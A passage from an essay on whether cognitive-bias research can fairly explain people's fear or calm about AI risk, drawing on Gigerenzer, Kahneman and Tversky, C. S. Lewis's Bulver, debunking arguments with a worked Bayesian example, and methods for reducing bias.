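In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accuses researchers of a bias toward seeing biases even where there are none. One of his examples is coin tossing. Many people expect the sequence heads, heads, tails to be more common than three heads in a row. Psychologists have called this a mistake, because each sequence has a 1 in 8 chance in three tosses. But the intuition is correct for someone who watches four tosses, because heads, heads, tails occurs somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible results, and three heads in a row in only 3.

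Gigerenzer also argues that researchers mistake random errors for systematic ones. Someone who is unsure how many people die of each cause will give answers that are too close to the middle. They will seem to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, which is the pattern Lichtenstein and colleagues found, even if they have no tendency to exaggerate rare dangers.

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky answered criticism from Gigerenzer. They denied having claimed that people always reason badly. They accepted that some errors become less common when a problem gives frequencies instead of probabilities, but said the errors don't disappear.

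One of their experiments, which Yudkowsky describes, is particularly hard to explain away. They asked 125 students to choose a sequence of colors and offered them $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't occur without the shorter one, but 65% of the students chose it, probably because it looked more typical of a mostly green die. Unlike the intuition about coins, this choice is wrong however many rolls the students watch.

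Gigerenzer's criticism is therefore a good reason to check each supposed bias, but not to dismiss them all. It applies more strongly to AI than to dice, because nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe, whereas the best bet on a die can be calculated. People can also use his criticism selectively. Someone who shares the public's fear of AI may accuse psychologists of inventing biases to explain it, and then accept normalcy bias as the explanation for other people's calm.

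### When the cause of a belief matters

C. S. Lewis invented a character, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, since he can assume they are wrong and explain why they made the mistake. Philosophers call this kind of error the *genetic fallacy*, rejecting a claim only because of its origin.

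The origin of a belief can still matter. A *debunking argument* is an attempt to show that someone would hold a belief whether or not it was true, so their holding it is no evidence for it. If a thermometer always reads 20 degrees, its reading is no evidence of the room's temperature, though the room might still be at 20 degrees.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and then learns that a well-informed colleague is alarmed. She believes that he would be alarmed with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 30% if it weren't. Her estimate should rise to

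(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 18%.

She then discovers that he is alarmed only because of a bias that would have alarmed him just as much if AI were safe. His alarm is no longer evidence, so her estimate returns to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because she hasn't learned anything that suggests AI is safe.

Usually she can only suspect a bias. If she thinks there is a 50% chance he is biased, and that the bias would alarm 45% of people like him either way, her estimate should be about 13%.

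The same reasoning applies to a second colleague, equally well informed, who isn't alarmed. On the same assumptions, the probability that he isn't alarmed is 40% if the danger is real and 70% if it isn't, so hearing from him alone would lower her estimate from 10% to 6%. If she trusts both colleagues and they formed their views independently, she should end up at about 11%. If she dismisses only the alarmed one as biased, she ends up at 6%, and if she dismisses only the calm one, at 18%. Each dismissal may look reasonable by itself, but the second estimate is three times the first only because she examined a different colleague for bias.

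Debunking could lower her estimate below 10% in some cases. If she originally got the 10% from other people with the same bias, that figure loses its support too. She would also have to lower her estimate if people like her colleague were more likely to be alarmed when AI was safe than when it was dangerous, though it is hard to see why they would be.

This discussion treats alarm as a kind of testimony. When people can check an argument themselves, its quality matters much more than someone's reasons for making it. El Louadi's objection that no AI had shown sustained self-improvement is no weaker if he is an optimist by temperament. Most people can't check such claims and have to rely on experts, so they have reason to ask what caused an expert's belief, as long as they ask this about experts on both sides.

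### Warnings from the people who make the diagnoses

Near the end of his catalogue, Yudkowsky cautions that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble some psychological error. He imagines a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A critic could call it apocalyptic and say that its author can't cope with modern technology, but that isn't evidence about how often asteroids hit the Earth, which someone has to study astronomy to find out.

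His rule is to refute an opponent's factual claims before discussing the opponent's psychology. If the claims contain no errors, he thinks, the psychology doesn't matter. The rule is slightly too strict, since people who can't check the claims themselves may need to know whether a source is reliable, but it is good advice for commentators with the time and knowledge to check.

Yudkowsky also thinks that diagnoses of bias are harder to abuse than psychoanalysis. Someone who accuses a forecaster of the conjunction fallacy will naturally list the unnecessary details in the forecast, which everyone can examine. That defence works for the conjunction fallacy but not for every bias in the catalogues. Accusing someone of normalcy bias or of being influenced by films doesn't identify any step in their reasoning.

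Similarly, someone who learns from research on overconfidence that experts are often surprised may decide to ignore an expert who disagrees with them. Yudkowsky answers that the same research should make people less confident in their own opinions.

Ng reaches a similar view in his letter in The Batch. After listing five incentives for spreading fear of AI, he admits that the motives of any particular person "are hard to guess". He still finds motives useful for empathising with people and predicting their actions, and he encourages everyone to be open about their own. His list is therefore a reason to examine a company's claims more closely, but not to think they are false.

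### Better uses for the research

Knowing about a bias is rarely enough to avoid it. In an experiment Yudkowsky describes, people judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Among those who didn't know what had happened, 24% thought the flood had been likely enough to require precautions. The figure was 57% among people told that the flood had happened, and 56% among people who were also told to avoid hindsight bias.

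Practice with feedback works better. Researchers asked people to answer factual questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The right answer should then have fallen outside the range 2% of the time. It fell outside 34% of the time at first, and 19% after participants had seen their scores and learned about overconfidence.

Roy-Stang and Davies recommend other methods that people can use on their own opinions, including *considering the opposite*. They cite research in which being aware of anchoring didn't help, but listing reasons why the anchor was irrelevant did. Someone calm about AI could write down what they would expect to see over the next two years if the danger were real, and someone alarmed could write down what they would expect if it weren't. If they date their notes, they will find it harder to claim later that they knew what would happen.

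A writer can also test a bias explanation by applying it to the opposite view. For example, before attributing fear of AI to vivid stories, they could ask whether they would accept the same explanation for the hope that AI will cure cancer. If they wouldn't, they need to explain how the two cases differ.

The research can also help people who write warnings. According to Roy-Stang and Davies, graphs of probabilities can make people less likely to neglect base rates, and telling people in advance that information may be misleading can reduce its influence. Framing experiments suggest that warnings should include both the chance of a bad outcome and the chance of avoiding it. A clear warning about AI would also specify the outcome, the period covered, who made the estimate and how much other experts disagree.

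Researchers could test the warning by showing it to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone what the experts had estimated. If the warning works, the people who read it will answer more accurately than those who don't. Some may become more worried and others less, depending on what they believed before.
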